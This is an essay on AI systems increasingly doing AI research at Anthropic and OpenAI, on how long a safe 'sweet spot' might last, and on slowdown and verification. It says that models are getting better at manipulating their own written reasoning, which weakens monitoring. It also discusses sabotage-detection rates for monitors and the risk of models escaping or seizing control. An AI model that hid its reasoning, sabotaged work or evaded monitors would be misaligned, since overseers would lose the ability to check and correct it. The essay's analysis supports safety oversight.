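Claude writes code so quickly that human review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and staff have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. Part of the solution has been to have Claude review code as well. Handing over the checking of safety research would also remove the delay, but it would remove the people who are there to catch what AI reviewers miss.

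### How much of its own development AI now does

The companies' disclosures from autumn 2026 show that AI does much of the work of building its successors, but people still choose most of that work. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led none of Anthropic's model research and development in February and 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic does about 90% of the work in collaboration with Claude, which handles large parts of it under close direction.

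If Claude's share kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% around January 2028, two months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. This projection is rough, since progress could speed up as better models arrive, or slow down because the last tasks are the ones AI does worst.

OpenAI's records suggest which tasks those are. Between January and August, its researchers gave agents more work of every kind, especially writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the agents' output. Attendance fell at some teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them.

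The speed-up from AI looks smaller on measures closer to actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much. METR estimates that improvement in the models themselves has sped up by a factor of about two. Anthropic warns that the first two figures are probably too high, but bottlenecks would also produce this pattern. For example, if coding originally took a little over half the time, making it eight times as fast and nothing else any faster would only double the overall speed.

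*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's estimate is based mainly on an index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

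The acceleration is hard to dismiss, since METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. However, Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where one would expect AI to improve fastest. The acceleration isn't evidence that AI has doubled the pace of alignment research.

### How long the sweet spot might last

In Patel's November interview, Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation from METR's report puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or AI could run into new bottlenecks.

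A safety plan has to work even if superintelligence arrives quickly. Christiano's estimate, which is one expert's judgement, gives a one in three chance that it arrives within a year. If nothing slows AI development, a plan that needs three years would fail in those cases, and also in any where superintelligence arrives in the second or third year.

On 6 September 2026, Pachocki warned that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, which suggests that companies aren't ready for the short timelines. OpenAI has mainly checked its models by reading their written reasoning. It avoids training on that reasoning so that the models have no direct incentive to hide anything there. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise, and the models have become better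 at manipulating their own reasoning.

Pachocki considers the need for defence against other dangerous AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly. This argument supports moving through the sweet spot quickly if a less careful developer is close behind, but staying there longer if the defenders' own models are the main danger. He concludes that the need for defence mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

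### Would companies use the time for safety?

A company could reach the sweet spot and use it to make AI more capable. Critics point out that AI companies already employ many human researchers, and most of them work on capabilities. When AI first matches those researchers, a rival will probably be only months behind, so the leading company will have the same reason as today to put most of its researchers on capabilities.

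A company might answer that its current models are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when the danger is closer. That answer would be more convincing if the company had already started. But it may not need to use most of its AI for safety work. If it devotes 5% of its effort to alignment now and keeps that share, the amount of alignment work will still grow greatly as AI does more of it. Whether that is enough depends on how much harder alignment gets with each new model, and on whether AI speeds up alignment and capabilities research equally.

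OpenAI says it gives automated alignment research high priority. Pachocki writes that the company could improve its models at mathematics but doesn't focus on this because it considers recursive self-improvement and automated alignment more urgent. Those two goals use much the same technology, so building an automated researcher is no evidence of whether it will work mostly on self-improvement or on alignment.

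In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted research on the model to more secure systems. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on this class of model fell by another 59.2%. The computing power used for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of that fall, so the total fell by only about 2%.

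Some of the other work may have been useful for safety, and OpenAI itself published the figures to show that companies put idle chips to other uses. But the figures suggest that limiting one model won't produce a slowdown or a surge of safety research unless somebody also decides what to use the chips for instead.

OpenAI says it will slow or stop developing or deploying systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and Pachocki says it will withhold further scaling on its own if necessary. This promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI decides for itself which safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify, but no system for verifying this exists yet. Neither company's promise sets a share of AI labour or computing power for safety research.

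Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why two companies may race even if both would rather slow down together. A company that races can gain a lead if its rival slows down, and it avoids falling behind if its rival races, so each may race whatever it expects the other to do. Axios also calls building AI infrastructure the most expensive bet of its kind in history, which makes a long slowdown costly even for companies that want one.

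Verification would help because neither company would have to slow down alone or take the other's word. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Amodei and Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic warns that a verified slowdown would be harder to achieve than arms control, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and whoever cheats might gain the lead.

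### How much restraint each plan needs

The speed-up calculation also gives a rough idea of how long people would have to hold back more capable AI. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, four years would separate AI that could greatly help with safety from AI that could take over. At twice that pace, the sweet spot would last two years. At ten times the pace, it would last about five months. Suppose also that each tool would take people 20 years to build alone, and that AI does its part of the work 100 times as fast, with the same illustrative shares as before:

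| Project | Time needed with AI's help | Delay needed if the sweet spot lasts two years | Delay needed if it lasts five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving software correct | 7 months | None | 2 months |
| Understanding models through experiments | 2.2 years | 2 months | 1.8 years |
| Emulating a brain | 8.1 years | 6.1 years | 7.7 years |

With these numbers, supporters of emulation need AI to be delayed by more than six years, however fast they expect it to advance. Emulated researchers running at five times human speed would then need another four years to do 20 years of thinking.

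The plan to understand models through experiments is much more sensitive to the pace of AI progress. A few careful companies might manage a two-month delay, but a delay of almost two years would probably require governments to act. The plan to use proofs needs the least restraint on AI development, but verified software would mainly protect against hacking and theft. People would still need to know what their models were aiming at.

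Bootstrapping requires many short pauses rather than one long halt. If developers spent three months testing each new generation before relying on it, ten handovers would require two and a half years of testing. Competition would put developers under pressure to shorten each pause, and a company might do so once the first few rounds of testing had found nothing wrong.

People also have to decide when to slow down. If they can manage only a limited amount of restraint, Carlsmith sees a case for saving it for the sweet spot, when AI can do much more with each month. But he doubts the amount is fixed, because an earlier slowdown could give companies and governments practice and make a later one easier.

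Christiano argues that companies should pause earlier, and stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. If they wait until AI is improving itself rapidly, China could steal the models, and the companies might be unable to slow down even if they saw their own AI going wrong. A company therefore needs good security to use the sweet spot, when AI is useful but not yet dangerous, because it can't prolong that period by pausing if a thief can keep improving the stolen models.

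### Measuring whether the sweet spot has begun

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how much AI research and development AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. These measures are useful, but the first would need to report safety research separately. If AI doubled the pace of capabilities research and made safety research only 20% faster, a single figure for all research would not show that safety was falling behind.

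Companies could test oversight by having some agents attempt harmless sabotage and counting how many attempts the monitors catch. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering in August. If each took 100 actions a day and one action in a million was real sabotage, there would be three attempts a day. Monitors that caught 95% would miss about one a week. Whether that was tolerable would depend on what one undetected act could do, so companies would also have to test whether a model could escape or seize control despite all their precautions.

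The third measure would show whether a company was using its best AI for safety. A company could publish the share of its computing power that goes to safety research and say in advance how that share would rise as models became more dangerous. It could also practise halting every agent, to find out how long this takes and whether work continues unnoticed elsewhere.

Outsiders would need to be able to trust the figures. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators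 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic now plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams.

The measurements also have to arrive in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. By Anthropic's figures, the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles in about that time. A five-month sweet spot that began on 15 July would have been nearly over.
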